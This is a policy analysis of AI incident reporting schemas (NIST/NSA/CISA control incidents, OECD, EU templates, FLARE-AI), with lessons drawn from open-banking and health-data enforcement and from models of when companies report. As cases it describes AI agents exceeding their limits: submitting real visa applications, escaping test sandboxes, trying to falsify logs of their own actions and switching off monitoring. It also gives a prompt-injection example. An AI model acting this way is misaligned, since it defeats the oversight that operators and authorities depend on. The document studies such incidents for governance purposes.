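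A common format would need more than one date field to show an authority where delays occurred. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives three dates for the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. The model submitted it in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were notified in early October. With only the first and last dates, an official could not tell how much of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip and how much came after.

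Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, besides the model's name, they need to know its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, since local laws differ. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the 12 forms had a field for the model's name but left these other details to free text or omitted them.

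Severity is harder to standardize because the harm an event caused may be very different from the harm it could have caused. A scale based only on actual harm would give every near miss the lowest score. Scoring only possible harm would make the result depend on each reporter's guess about what could have happened. Separate scores for actual and possible harm would be more useful, because officials could then search for events that did little damage but came close to disaster.

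### The American guidance of October 2026

The US government published its own definitions on October 16, 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI, as the administration usually does.

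A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits an operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent in Anthropic's tests had opened the real visa form and staff had stopped it before it submitted anything, that would probably have been a near-miss.

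This definition is much wider than those in the state laws and the EU's AI Act because it does not require harm. It would cover the internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May. But it is narrower in that it applies only to agents. A model that misreads a scan has taken no action outside its task, so the error would not be a control incident even if the patient died.

The guidance also separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. One event can be both. The July break-in was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, so the two companies could correctly have filed different kinds of report. The visa applications were only a control incident, because the model used a public form and did not attack any system or information.

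An AI system can be a deceiver as well as a source or target, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a NIST presentation (Nelson, 2026), as when an attacker uses it to write phishing messages or a defender uses it to run a decoy. A schema could have a field for the AI system's role and let a company choose more than one value.

The guidance treats prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in something the model reads, as a kind of instruction. If an agent opens a web page containing the hidden text "send me the customer list" and sends the list, it has followed an adversary's instruction, so the guidance does not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies if someone has deliberately built a backdoor into the model. The distinction is useful because a company whose agent obeyed an injected command has to keep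 attackers' text away from it, while a company whose agent crossed a boundary without being told to has to find out why.

However, a company can apply this distinction only once it knows the cause, and it may have to send a first notice before then. If reporting were compulsory for control incidents alone, a company could delay by saying it had not yet ruled out a prompt injection. An authority could avoid this by accepting "cause unknown" and requiring a correction later.

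Even the agencies behind the joint guidance have described control incidents in ways that would produce different counts. In a press release four days after the guidance, NSA (2026) wrote that these incidents involve actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance does not require real-world impacts. If an agent switched off its own monitoring inside a sealed test, that would be a control incident under the guidance, but probably not under the press release.

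The word "significant" leaves even more room for disagreement. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the AI companies' own researchers say hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. One company could report 20 control incidents and another 2,000 from the same logs, depending on which escapes each considered significant. The guidance advises each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leaves a common scale to future work.

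It is more specific about evidence. Hoefer lists what the guidance asks companies to do after an incident:

- preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did;
- keep logs that are resistant to tampering;
- analyze the root cause and write an after-action report;
- strengthen their controls before the system resumes operation.

OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, so it is sensible to ask for tamper-resistant logs. But the guidance has no legal force, and its details are not yet settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, and lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas for future work.

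### The OECD's framework and the EU's templates

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 that governments can adapt to their own laws. Longpre and colleagues count 29 fields in it, 7 of them compulsory. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly do so. The framework therefore covers near misses, and its harm categories are broad enough for hospitals, employers and banks. But the OECD cannot require anyone to file a report, and adopting the framework does not by itself create a shared database.

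The EU's templates are backed by a legal duty to report incidents. The Code of Practice sets out nine items that developers of the largest general-purpose models should record, including the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The developer must also analyze the root cause, covering the inputs, the outputs and any safeguard that failed, and note related patterns such as near misses. The list omits the date the company detected the incident, although the reporting deadline runs from that date. For high-risk systems, the European Commission issued a draft template with its guidance on Article 73.

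The main omission from the EU's templates is near misses, which appear only as background to a serious incident because the law requires companies to report only "serious incidents". The EU therefore collects good explanations of a few events, whereas the American definitions would produce many reports of uneven quality if companies used them.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, is mainly for researchers and users who find a flaw in someone else's AI product. A "flaw" is any condition or behavior that allows an AI system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it has done harm. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

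- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions determine which fields appear next. If the person answers yes to the third, the process stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because sending such material as evidence may itself be a crime. A full report can have up to 30 fields, but only 6 are compulsory.

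The finished report is in JSON-LD, a text format that lets each field link to its definition, so a receiving computer can look up what "incident" means in that record. The person can download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. If the report identifies a particular model, the software suggests recipients.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, including 9 people from AI developers. Security researchers also tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained of ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, so the team changed the form. The trial tested usability, and Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps companies deal with them faster.

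FLARE-AI covers 22 of the kinds of information the survey looked for and the OECD's framework covers 21, so FLARE-AI's improvement is mostly in sorting and delivering reports. It does not prepare filings for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so a company with a legal duty to report would still need another form.

The visa applications show how differently the four schemes would treat one event:

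| Scheme | How it would probably treat the visa applications |
|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | A control incident |
| OECD framework | A hazard at most, because nobody suffered harm |
| EU templates | Nothing to report |
| FLARE-AI | A flaw, and arguably also an incident |

FLARE-AI's wording makes the last entry uncertain. The paper defines an incident as an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation, which would include the visa applications. But the first question on the form is about harm, and the answer is no for the visa applications.

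### What cybersecurity standards offer

Software security has had a partial solution since 1999, when the CVE program began giving publicly known software flaws their own numbers. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool. A bank, a software vendor and a government agency can all use that number and know that they mean the same flaw. A companion list, CWE, classifies the underlying kinds of weakness.

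STIX is a format for describing threats. It divides a report into linked objects, such as an attacker, a technique and a trace to look for, each with its own identifier and the time of its last change. TAXII is a set of rules for moving those objects between servers over an encrypted web connection. If Hugging Face had published its intruder's traces in STIX, other companies' software could have fetched them through TAXII and started searching for them without anyone entering them by hand.

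AI reports can reuse much of the existing security formats. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI's reports to be compatible with CVE and CWE, and the administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for adding AI to existing incident response practice. But the security formats have the least detail on incidents, where AI reports need it most. In STIX 2.1, the current version, the "incident" object is only a placeholder with little more than a name and a description.

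AI failures can also be harder to reproduce than software flaws, which affects the fields a common format needs. A software flaw usually appears every time under the same conditions, whereas Wasi and colleagues note that the same model may behave differently when given new prompts or unfamiliar data. If an agent breaks out of its task in 1% of runs, an investigator who repeats the test 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no failures (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A field that only recorded whether someone had reproduced the problem would be misleading, so the record should give the number of attempts and failures.

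A CVE entry can list the affected versions of a program because the vendor numbers them. But a developer may update a hosted AI model without telling customers, so a deployer may not know which version failed. An AI system's behavior also continues to change in operation as it meets real users, data and tools, according to Japan's AI Safety Institute. Two hospitals using the same model version may see different failures if their instructions and document libraries differ. The record therefore needs to include the time of the failure, so the developer can look up the version, and a description of the tools and instructions around the model.

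The cause of an AI incident may remain unknown long after the event. A programmer can usually find the faulty line of code in ordinary software, but nobody can point to a line that explains why a model used a live website. Japan AISI warns that ordinary incident response does not deal adequately with causes nobody can observe, and that an organization unable to tell how far a problem extends may shut down more than it needs to. A schema should record what people saw separately from what they think caused it, and note how confident they are.

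### A record of the visa applications

The record below combines fields from these schemes. Anthropic would have to supply the entries marked "developer".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number and version of record | Example 1, version 1 |
| Type of event | Control incident |
| Role of the AI system | Source |
| Instructed by the operator or an attacker? | No; the task was to fill in a practice form |
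| Developer | Anthropic |
| Model, version and tools | Developer |
| Stage | Testing |
| Organization affected | US State Department |
| What happened | The model submitted incomplete visa applications on a live government website |
| First and last occurrence | May 2026 and August 2026 |
| Date detected | Developer |
| Affected organization told | By October 9, 2026 |
| Number of events | 1 episode with 20 submissions, 1 in May and 19 in August |
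| Test runs in which it could have happened | Developer |
| Actual harm | None known; nobody processed the applications |
| Possible harm | No agreed scale |
| Immediate trigger | The practice form failed to load |
| Underlying cause, and confidence in it | Developer |
| Evidence kept | Developer |

The number of test runs would change how an official read the case. If the model went to the real website in 20 of the 25 times the practice form failed to load, the behavior was close to normal for that model, but if the form failed to load two million times, the behavior was rare. No public count of incidents can distinguish these possibilities.

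An empty field could mean that Anthropic did not know the answer, that the question did not apply, or that the company chose not to say. The schema should give each of these its own value. Otherwise a company could withhold the date of detection and leave officials to assume that nobody had recorded it.

The record also depends on a judgment that the 20 submissions between May and August were one episode, since the same fault seems to have produced them. If the May application had a different cause, Anthropic should split the record in two. The event number and version history would let it do so without losing the original report.

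### Standardize now or wait?

There are good reasons to wait before adopting a common format. People have only recently begun to study agents that escape from tests, and the state legislatures have already adopted a definition that no known escape clearly meets. A schema built around that definition would have had fields for deaths and stolen weights, but none for agents that leave each other messages on a wiki. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any list of flaws reflects a view of acceptable behavior that others may dispute. Wasi and colleagues warn that large companies can capture a technical standard and use it to keep smaller competitors out.

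Official standards can also be slow to change. According to Nelson's timeline, NIST revised its main guide to handling computer incidents in 2012 and not again until 2025. An AI schema updated that slowly would be out of date for most of the time it was in use.

But waiting also causes problems, because companies are already collecting data in incompatible ways, and details they don't record now, such as a model's version, can't be reliably added years later. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, found that incident reporting lacked standard categories and procedures in most jurisdictions, while work on AI fairness was much further along.

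This suggests standardizing facts early and categories later. Dates, model versions, numbers of runs, the organizations affected and the location of the logs will be useful whatever theory of AI failure prevails. Labels such as "loss of control" or "deception" are more likely to change, and staff can relabel an old report only if it contains the underlying facts.

Earlier standards suggest that mistakes in a format can be fixed later without losing the information, though the change is inconvenient. CVE numbers originally had room for only 9,999 flaws a year, and the program had to lengthen them in 2014. STIX changed data formats in its second version, so companies had to convert their old files.

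Before adopting a category, an authority could give two teams the same 50 incidents and compare their labels. The comparison should account for agreement by chance. If each team labels 80% of incidents "uninstructed", they would agree on 68% even if they assigned the labels at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Agreement on 80% would then be a poor result, and the definition would need more work before anyone used it to compare companies.

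Changing a category's definition later can create a false trend. When the United States adopted a new system for classifying causes of death in 1999, the number of deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia fell by about 30% because of the new rules. Statisticians could measure this effect because they had classified a large set of deaths from 1996 under both systems. An AI authority could do the same whenever it changed a definition, and it would need only a few people to relabel perhaps a thousand reports a year.

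## What happened when banks and hospitals had to open data interfaces

A common format is useful only if companies supply the data on time and the connection works. AI developers have no track record of running legally required data connections, but banks and the makers of medical-record software for American hospitals do. British banks now answer almost three billion requests a month through interfaces that the law required them to build. In American health care, the government took nine years to act against companies suspected of blocking data.

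### Nine British banks, one specification

In August 2016 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the older, larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. In response, it decided to let customers take their data elsewhere. On February 2, 2017 it issued *The Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* (2017). Its data rules apply to nine banks: Allied Irish, Bank of Ireland, Barclays, Danske, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, Royal Bank of Scotland (now NatWest) and Santander.

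The banks had to release general information, such as branch locations, prices and terms, by March 31, 2017. By January 13, 2018, they had to let outside companies access customers' transactions and start payments if the customer agreed. All of this had to be free and continuously available.

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to read her bank account. The app sends her to the bank, which checks her identity and asks what she agrees to share. The bank then issues the app a digital token, which the app presents whenever it requests her transactions. She never gives the app her password, and the bank can confirm which company is making the request by checking a directory of approved companies.

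The CMA's order made the nine banks set up and pay for the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), legally named Open Banking Limited, to write a single technical standard. The standard had to cover data formats, security, the approval of outside companies and redress for customers. An independent trustee led the work and could give the banks written directions. In *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review*, a report for the CMA, Baker (2022) considers it right to have left the details to the trustee, because nobody could have specified them in advance. The drawback was that the parties disagreed about what the order covered.

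### Missed deadlines and a budget that grew

Six of the nine banks told the CMA that they would miss the January 2018 deadline. According to its *Retail banking market investigation*, the CMA issued a formal direction to each of them on December 19, 2017, more than three weeks before the deadline. Each direction set a timetable for providing the missing data and required the bank to report its progress.

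| Bank | CMA lifted the direction | Time after the original deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Scotland | February 27, 2018 | 6 weeks |
| Nationwide | March 6, 2018 | 7 weeks |
| HSBC | June 13, 2018 | 5 months |
| Barclays | July 20, 2018 | 6 months |
| Bank of Ireland | December 12, 2018 | 11 months |
| Santander | September 29, 2021 | 3 years and 8 months |

Santander's last outstanding item concerned one subsidiary, Cater Allen, so most of its customers probably had access much earlier.

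The next dispute was over "app-to-app" redirection, which the standard required. It opens the bank's own mobile app so that a customer can approve access with a fingerprint instead of typing a password into a web page. OBIE's *Trustee Directions issued to Bank of Ireland, Danske Bank and HSBCG* (2018) reports that the three banks had confirmed delays of up to six months. Five banks had still not finished by April 1, 2019, when the CMA followed the trustee's recommendation and directed them to do so, as OBIE's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019) records. The other four had met the deadline. Banks that expected to be several months late had to hire outside professionals to check their plans and monitor their progress. Lloyds satisfied the CMA by August 2019, but Bank of Ireland took until June 2023.

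At the time, the CMA had no power to fine a bank for breaching such an order. It could publicly name the bank, set deadlines and go to court. These powers were enough to get most of the banks connected within months, but they did little to speed up the slowest. In September 2024 the CMA announced that Allied Irish and Bank of Ireland had met all the requirements, completing a program it had expected to take about two years. Some of the delay came from the pandemic and from requirements the CMA added along the way, such as recurring payments between a customer's own accounts.

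The CMA had also expected the standards body and its trustee to cost the industry no more than £20 million, but the cost passed £150 million. Baker thinks advice from people who had run large technology projects in finance would have exposed some of the problems at the start.

The body was badly run. An independent investigator, Alison White, found in 2021 that the former trustee had not ensured that it was properly managed. For most of the trustee's tenure it had a board of two, and it employed only contractors. The trustee chaired the body and also monitored whether the banks that funded it were complying. Baker attributes much of this to the belief that the body would exist for only two years, which nobody formally reviewed when the timetable slipped. Proposals made in 2019 to improve the body's governance never reached the CMA's senior executives. Baker was a non-executive director of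 the CMA, so she was reviewing her own organization, but her criticism of it is blunt.

### Measuring whether the interfaces work

The standards body supplied software that sends test requests to a bank's interface and checks the replies against the specification. This conformance test can catch a wrongly formatted date before customers rely on the interface. Because the test cannot show that the interface will stay up on a busy payday, the body also publishes monthly performance figures.

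Open Banking Limited reported that the interfaces handled 2.92 billion successful requests in September 2026. They took 327 milliseconds to respond and were available an average of 99.51% of the time, which means about three and a half hours of downtime in the month. The failure rate was 0.48%, so about 14 million requests failed if that rate held across all of them.

These results only just meet the British benchmarks of 99.5% for availability and 0.5% for errors. EU rules instead compare an interface with the bank's own website and app. Open Banking Limited's *Availability and performance* argues that this would let a bank with a poor website comply with a poor interface. Open Banking Limited based its benchmarks for availability and speed on the best performers among the nine banks at the end of 2018. Individual banks can be compared with the same benchmarks. For example, Santander's *Our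 performance and availability* shows its error rate falling from 0.26% in April 2026 to 0.02% in June.

The CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision* counted more than six million users of the interfaces by June 2022, over a tenth of British consumers who use digital services. Open Banking Limited reported 18.81 million "user connections" and 40.16 million payments for June 2026. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* (2026) points out that connections are not the same as users, because someone who links accounts through two brands counts twice. Usage has therefore grown since 2022, but not necessarily threefold.

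It is harder to show that the order caused the good performance. Finextra's *How did UK open banking APIs perform from 2023 to 2024* compares the nine banks named in the order with banks outside it. Newer banks such as Monzo and Tide were faster and more reliable than some of the nine, so a company with modern systems may do well without an order. Traditional banks outside the order were far behind. This fits the view that the order helped older banks most, although the nine are also larger and can spend more on technology.

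### The EU left the specification to the market

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gave outside companies a similar right of access to customers' accounts in every member state. Its detailed technical rules took effect in September 2019. Unlike the British order, PSD2 created no body to write a common specification. A bank could build a dedicated interface or give outside companies access through the one its customers used. Industry groups wrote several competing specifications, and banks implemented even the same specification differently, so a company that wanted to serve the whole EU had to adapt its software repeatedly.

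Companies also complained that banks put obstacles in customers' way. A bank might make a customer prove her identity twice, type in a long account number or register the outside company with the bank separately. The bank could defend each step as a security measure, but each also gave customers a reason to give up. In 2020 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank regulators, published a non-binding opinion on which practices were unlawful obstacles. The following year it asked national regulators to make banks remove them.

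Banks and outside companies also disagreed about what should happen when a dedicated interface failed. The companies wanted to fall back on the customer's own login page, which many had used before PSD2. Banks did not want to maintain two means of access, and the login page could expose far more data than a company needed. Under the compromise, a bank had to keep a fallback unless its national regulator exempted it. To qualify for an exemption, the bank had to show that its interface met the rules and that companies had used it widely for at least three months. An outside company's access therefore depended partly on how strictly each country's regulator checked these conditions.

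The EU has since negotiated a reform. Member states' ambassadors approved the text on April 22, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook* described it that spring as awaiting formal adoption. It would change the rules in several ways:

- Banks would have to provide a dedicated interface, as Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) explains.
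- They would no longer need a permanent fallback, and basic access would stay free, Albu writes in the trade publication The Paypers.
- The law would ban specific obstacles, such as making customers enter account identifiers by hand, according to a company blog by Binar.
- The EBA would write technical standards on performance, uptime and fallback arrangements, according to the lawyers Zammit and Savona.

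Ifrim notes that many of these requirements already existed in lower-level rules or non-binding guidance. The main change is therefore that companies could enforce as law what regulators had previously recommended. The reform still does not impose a single technical specification across the EU.

PSD2 applied in Britain too, and the CMA aligned its order with the directive's deadline, so the British and EU regimes are unusually easy to compare. Both provided nearly the same right of access, but Britain added a common specification and a body to maintain it. The EU has since decided to reopen its rules on interface quality, which suggests that the right alone was not enough.

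### Australia penalizes wrong data as well as late data

Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people transfer data about themselves to approved companies. It has covered banks since July 2020 and energy companies since November 2022. The government sets the technical standards, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the rules. The ACCC can issue infringement notices for fixed sums, which companies can pay without admitting a breach.

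Bank of Queensland paid the first penalty, A$133,200, in July 2022 (Bragg, 2022, *Aussie bank pays penalty for alleged breach of open banking rules*). The ACCC also penalized ING, partly because the bank's website said its data-sharing service had been running since July 2021 when it had not (ACCC, *ING Bank pays penalties for alleged breaches of Consumer Data Right Rules*). An authority that relied on companies' own statements would have believed the service was working.

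Later cases concerned inaccurate data. The ACCC called data quality a priority in *HSBC pays penalties for alleged breaches of Consumer Data Right Rules*. In 2025 National Australia Bank paid A$751,200 under four notices of A$187,800 each for allegedly failing to disclose customers' credit limits, or to disclose them accurately, according to the ACCC's *National Australia Bank pays $751,200 in penalties for alleged breaches*. A lender relying on a wrong limit could misjudge how much someone can afford to borrow, even if the interface returned the data promptly and in the right format.

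In December 2025 Commonwealth Bank paid the highest total penalty so far, A$792,000, for failing to enable data sharing for some business and partnership accounts (Cyber Daily's *CommBank fined $792k over breaches of Consumer Data Right Rules* (2025)). That was less than an hour's profit for a bank that earns more than A$10 billion a year, so the publicity and the order to fix the fault probably mattered more.

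Enforcement did not make Australia's system popular. The Nightly's *National Australia Bank fined over data-sharing scheme* (2025) reports 530,000 users and 582 million requests in the second half of 2024, or about 97 million requests a month. British banks handled 30 times that monthly number in September 2026, for a population about two and a half times as large. The dates differ, and people can also use the British interfaces to make payments. The ACCC's *Commonwealth Bank pays penalties and offers redress for alleged breaches* reports that the number of participating companies rose 55% in the first half of 2025, so Australian use may have grown since.

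### Nine years without a penalty in American health care

By the mid-2010s most American hospitals kept electronic records but often could not send them to one another or to patients. Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026) reports that federal policymakers attributed this to restrictive contracts, proprietary interfaces, excessive fees and deliberate delays. A software company benefits when a hospital cannot easily move its records to a competitor's system.

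The first of the government's two tools was certification. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software that meets its standards, including a common interface that lets apps fetch a patient's record. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some federal programs, so nearly all large developers need it.

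The second tool was a ban on "information blocking", which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. Software developers and exchange networks break the rule if they should have known that a practice was likely to interfere. Hospitals and doctors break it only if they knew that the practice was both likely to interfere and unreasonable. There are exceptions for purposes such as privacy, security and preventing harm.

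| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Congress bans information blocking |
| April 2021 | The ban becomes a condition of certification |
| October 2022 | The ban covers essentially all electronic records used to make decisions about patients |
| September 2023 | Developers and networks can be fined |
| July 2024 | The government finalizes Medicare payment cuts for hospitals and doctors |
| September 2025 | The health department makes enforcement a priority |
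| February 2026 | ONC announces its first notices to developers |

*Grants, Contracts, and Other Agreements* (2023), a rule from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), originally allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation. Inflation adjustments raised the maximum to $1,327,209 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *HHS Inflates Health Violation Fines for Fairness* (2026). Healthcare Dive quotes Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, as saying that the law doesn't define an instance of blocking, so penalties could in theory be "quite large". If 100 blocked requests counted as 100 violations, the maximum would be almost $133 million.

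In the autumn of 2025, two years after fines became possible, the inspector general had still not made public any investigation or enforcement action under the rule, according to McDermott's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement "crackdown"*. Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the government's portal had nonetheless received more than 1,600 complaints by mid-February 2026, mostly from patients and their representatives.

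The February 2026 notices to developers of certified software concerned potential violations. A developer can reply that it is following the rules. If ONC disagrees, the two work out a plan to correct the fault, and the developer loses its certification only if it neglects the plan. ONC can also refer a case to the inspector general for a fine. Spencer Fane's account, dated March 25, mentions no completed case.

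Private companies moved faster. Real Time Medical Systems analyzes nursing-home records to spot patients in decline. It sued the record-software company PointClickCare for blocking its automated access with image puzzles, some impossible to solve. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order stopping the practice while the case continued. Real Time relied on state law against unfair competition and cited the federal ban as evidence that the blocking was unfair.

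Data exchange grew even without federal penalties. Alston & Bird reported that nearly 500 million records had passed through TEFCA, the national exchange framework, by February 2026. Olsen (2026) described a further surge by June, when ONC awarded a contract to oversee the framework's rules, in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*. But a count of records exchanged does not capture a month's delay or a refused request. In *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, Olsen (2026) reported ONC's finding that fewer companies may be impeding the flow of data but that some could be doing so frequently.

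Meanwhile, ONC now checks less in advance. Its October 2026 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The rule also postpones decisions on information blocking, which pleased the software vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026). Under its *Real World Testing Condition and Maintenance of Certification Requirements Enforcement Discretion Notice*, ONC excused developers from submitting plans for testing their software in real use in 2026. It runs an automated monitor of health interfaces, Lantern, and in June it offered funding to add user feedback (Health IT Answers' *What's Happening at the ONC* (2026)). Fewer advance checks may be reasonable if ONC follows up complaints quickly, but it has only just begun to do so.

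### What separated the better regimes

| | Britain | EU under PSD2 | Australia | US health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | One | Several, written by industry | One | One for certified software |
| Quality figures | Published monthly against common benchmarks | Each bank publishes its own | Published by the government | Automated monitor; less testing in real use |
| Who runs it | A body funded by the nine banks | Nobody for the EU as a whole | Government | Government and private certifiers |
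| First official action | Before the main deadline | Varied by country | Two years after launch | Nine years after the ban |

The comparison between Britain and the EU supports a single specification, which would also reduce the number of connections needed. If 15 AI developers reported to five authorities that each used a different format, the developers would have to build 75 connections. With a common format, each developer and each authority would build one, for a total of 20.

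Measurement needs to cover accuracy as well as availability. Britain's monthly figures would reveal an interface that keeps crashing, but not one that consistently returns the wrong credit limit, as National Australia Bank's did.

Someone also has to be paid to run the system after the law passes. The British body kept nine competing banks working to one standard, even though it was poorly managed, and the EU had no equivalent. Split evenly, £150 million comes to about £17 million per bank. An interface that carried a few daily totals would cost much less, but Britain's experience is a good reason to distrust the first cost estimate and to give the body a proper board from the start.

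The evidence suggests that quick enforcement matters more than large penalties. The CMA got results by issuing directions, without imposing fines. In American health care, the maximum penalty was above $1 million, but there was no known federal penalty in more than two years. However, the four regimes had different technologies and customers, so comparing them cannot show how much each feature contributed. Low use in Australia is less worrying for AI, because an authority receiving safety data would not need to attract millions of customers.

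### Who would notice bad safety data?

All these interfaces have users who notice when they fail. When a budgeting app cannot reach a bank, its customers see the problem the same day, and its developer knows which bank is responsible. Patients complain when they cannot get their records, and Real Time had enough money at stake to sue. Customers and patients can also recognize many errors in their data, because they know roughly what they spent and which illnesses they have had.

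An authority receiving AI safety data would have much less help detecting errors. If a developer understated its count of unauthorized connections, no product would stop working, and Britain's performance figures would show no fault in the interface.

Developers would also have more reason than banks to send bad data. A bank needs accurate transaction records to run its business, and those records seldom show that it did anything wrong. A developer's figures on its agents' misconduct could count against it, and monitoring the agents less closely would lower those figures.

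Another part of the British order is a better model for this problem. That part required banks to publish how willing their customers were to recommend them, and the nine largest had to release the results through their interfaces. A bank with unhappy customers had a reason to choose a flattering survey, so the CMA required a common method and had to approve the sampling and questions. An AI authority could likewise approve developers' methods for monitoring their agents and counting violations before comparing their figures.

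## Do penalties or protection bring out more safety reports?

An authority can approve a developer's method for counting its agents' violations, but the developer still decides whether to report what it finds. The law can give the developer more reason to report by penalizing it for withholding findings or by reducing the legal risk of disclosing them.

### The company's choice

Suppose a company discovers that its agent has broken into another company's systems, and nobody outside knows. Reporting the break-in costs D, which includes lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If the company stays silent, someone may still discover the break-in, with probability q. The company then bears D anyway and also pays a fine, F, for concealment. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

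D < q(F + D)

If D is $10 million and q is 10%, the fine must exceed $90 million. If a safe harbor cuts the cost of reporting to $4 million but leaves a company that conceals the break-in exposed to the full $10 million, the fine needs to exceed only $30 million.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is far below both figures. With a 10% chance of discovery and no safe harbor, it makes reporting worthwhile only when D is below about $111,000. If reporting would cost a company $10 million, the company would have to think discovery at least 91% likely for reporting to be worthwhile. The EU's maximum fine, $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, would make reporting worthwhile at that cost even with a discovery chance below 1%, if the company expected to pay the fine in full.

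A fine for the break-in itself adds to D, because the company pays it whether it reports the break-in or is caught hiding it. At a 10% chance of discovery, each extra $1 million in that fine requires raising the fine for concealment by $9 million to keep reporting worthwhile.

The model assumes that the company knows about the incident, but a fine for concealment would not have helped OpenAI detect the Medicare breach sooner. It treats the company as one person, although the manager who decides may have moved to another job by the time anyone finds out. It also gives D the same value in both cases, but a cover-up usually damages a company's reputation more than a confession does. Finally, it leaves out the fact that some people report because they think they should, whatever the consequences.

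The chance of discovery also differs between incidents. Hugging Face had detailed records of its intruder, so OpenAI could hardly have expected its role to stay secret for long. But if a model deceives its developer in an offline test, the chance of discovery may be close to zero. A fixed fine therefore works best for incidents that outsiders would probably have found anyway.

### Audits and honest ignorance

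An authority can raise q by auditing companies. In *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) modeled a law that requires companies to report security breaches to an authority, which audits some of the companies that report nothing.

The model has two identical companies with connected systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each company chooses how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The authority passes on the lessons from each report, which makes breaches less likely to spread. But a company gains nothing from its own report, because the lessons help only the other company.

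An audit in this model always finds a breach if there was one. The company then bears the cost of disclosure and pays a sanction. In the notation used above, a company reports only if the probability of an audit is at least

D / (D + F)

This rearranges the earlier condition and assumes that audits are the only means of discovery. If the authority never audits anyone, even an enormous sanction produces no reports as long as disclosure has any downside.

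These audits cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. In their figures, Laube and Böhme assume that companies miss 20% of their breaches, an assumption the two consider optimistic. With D at $10 million, F at $90 million and a 10% chance of an audit, an honest company that has missed a breach has a 10% chance of losing $100 million. A larger fine would let the authority do fewer audits, but it would hurt that company more. Auditing more than necessary also raises the total cost to society and can lead companies to spend too much on security.

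Laube and Böhme illustrate the scale of the problem using Germany, which had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees. If the sanction equaled the cost of disclosure, the authority would have to audit 40,000 of them. They conclude that disclosure laws make most sense when disclosure costs little, breaches spread easily, companies detect most breaches and the authority makes good use of reports. They had no evidence on whether authorities use reports well, and called the laws questionable without such evidence.

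Auditing a large share of developers is much easier in frontier AI, where auditing half of 15 developers would mean seven or eight audits a year. But no auditor would find everything in the billions of runs that OpenAI had to review. If an audit had a one-in-five chance of finding a hidden incident, auditing half the developers would give a q of only 10%, and the necessary fine would still be $90 million.

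Auditors of an AI developer could also read its internal messages, which often show whether staff knew about an incident. The law could then reserve the heaviest fines for deliberate concealment. That would be fairer to honest companies, but it would give others a reason not to look for incidents.

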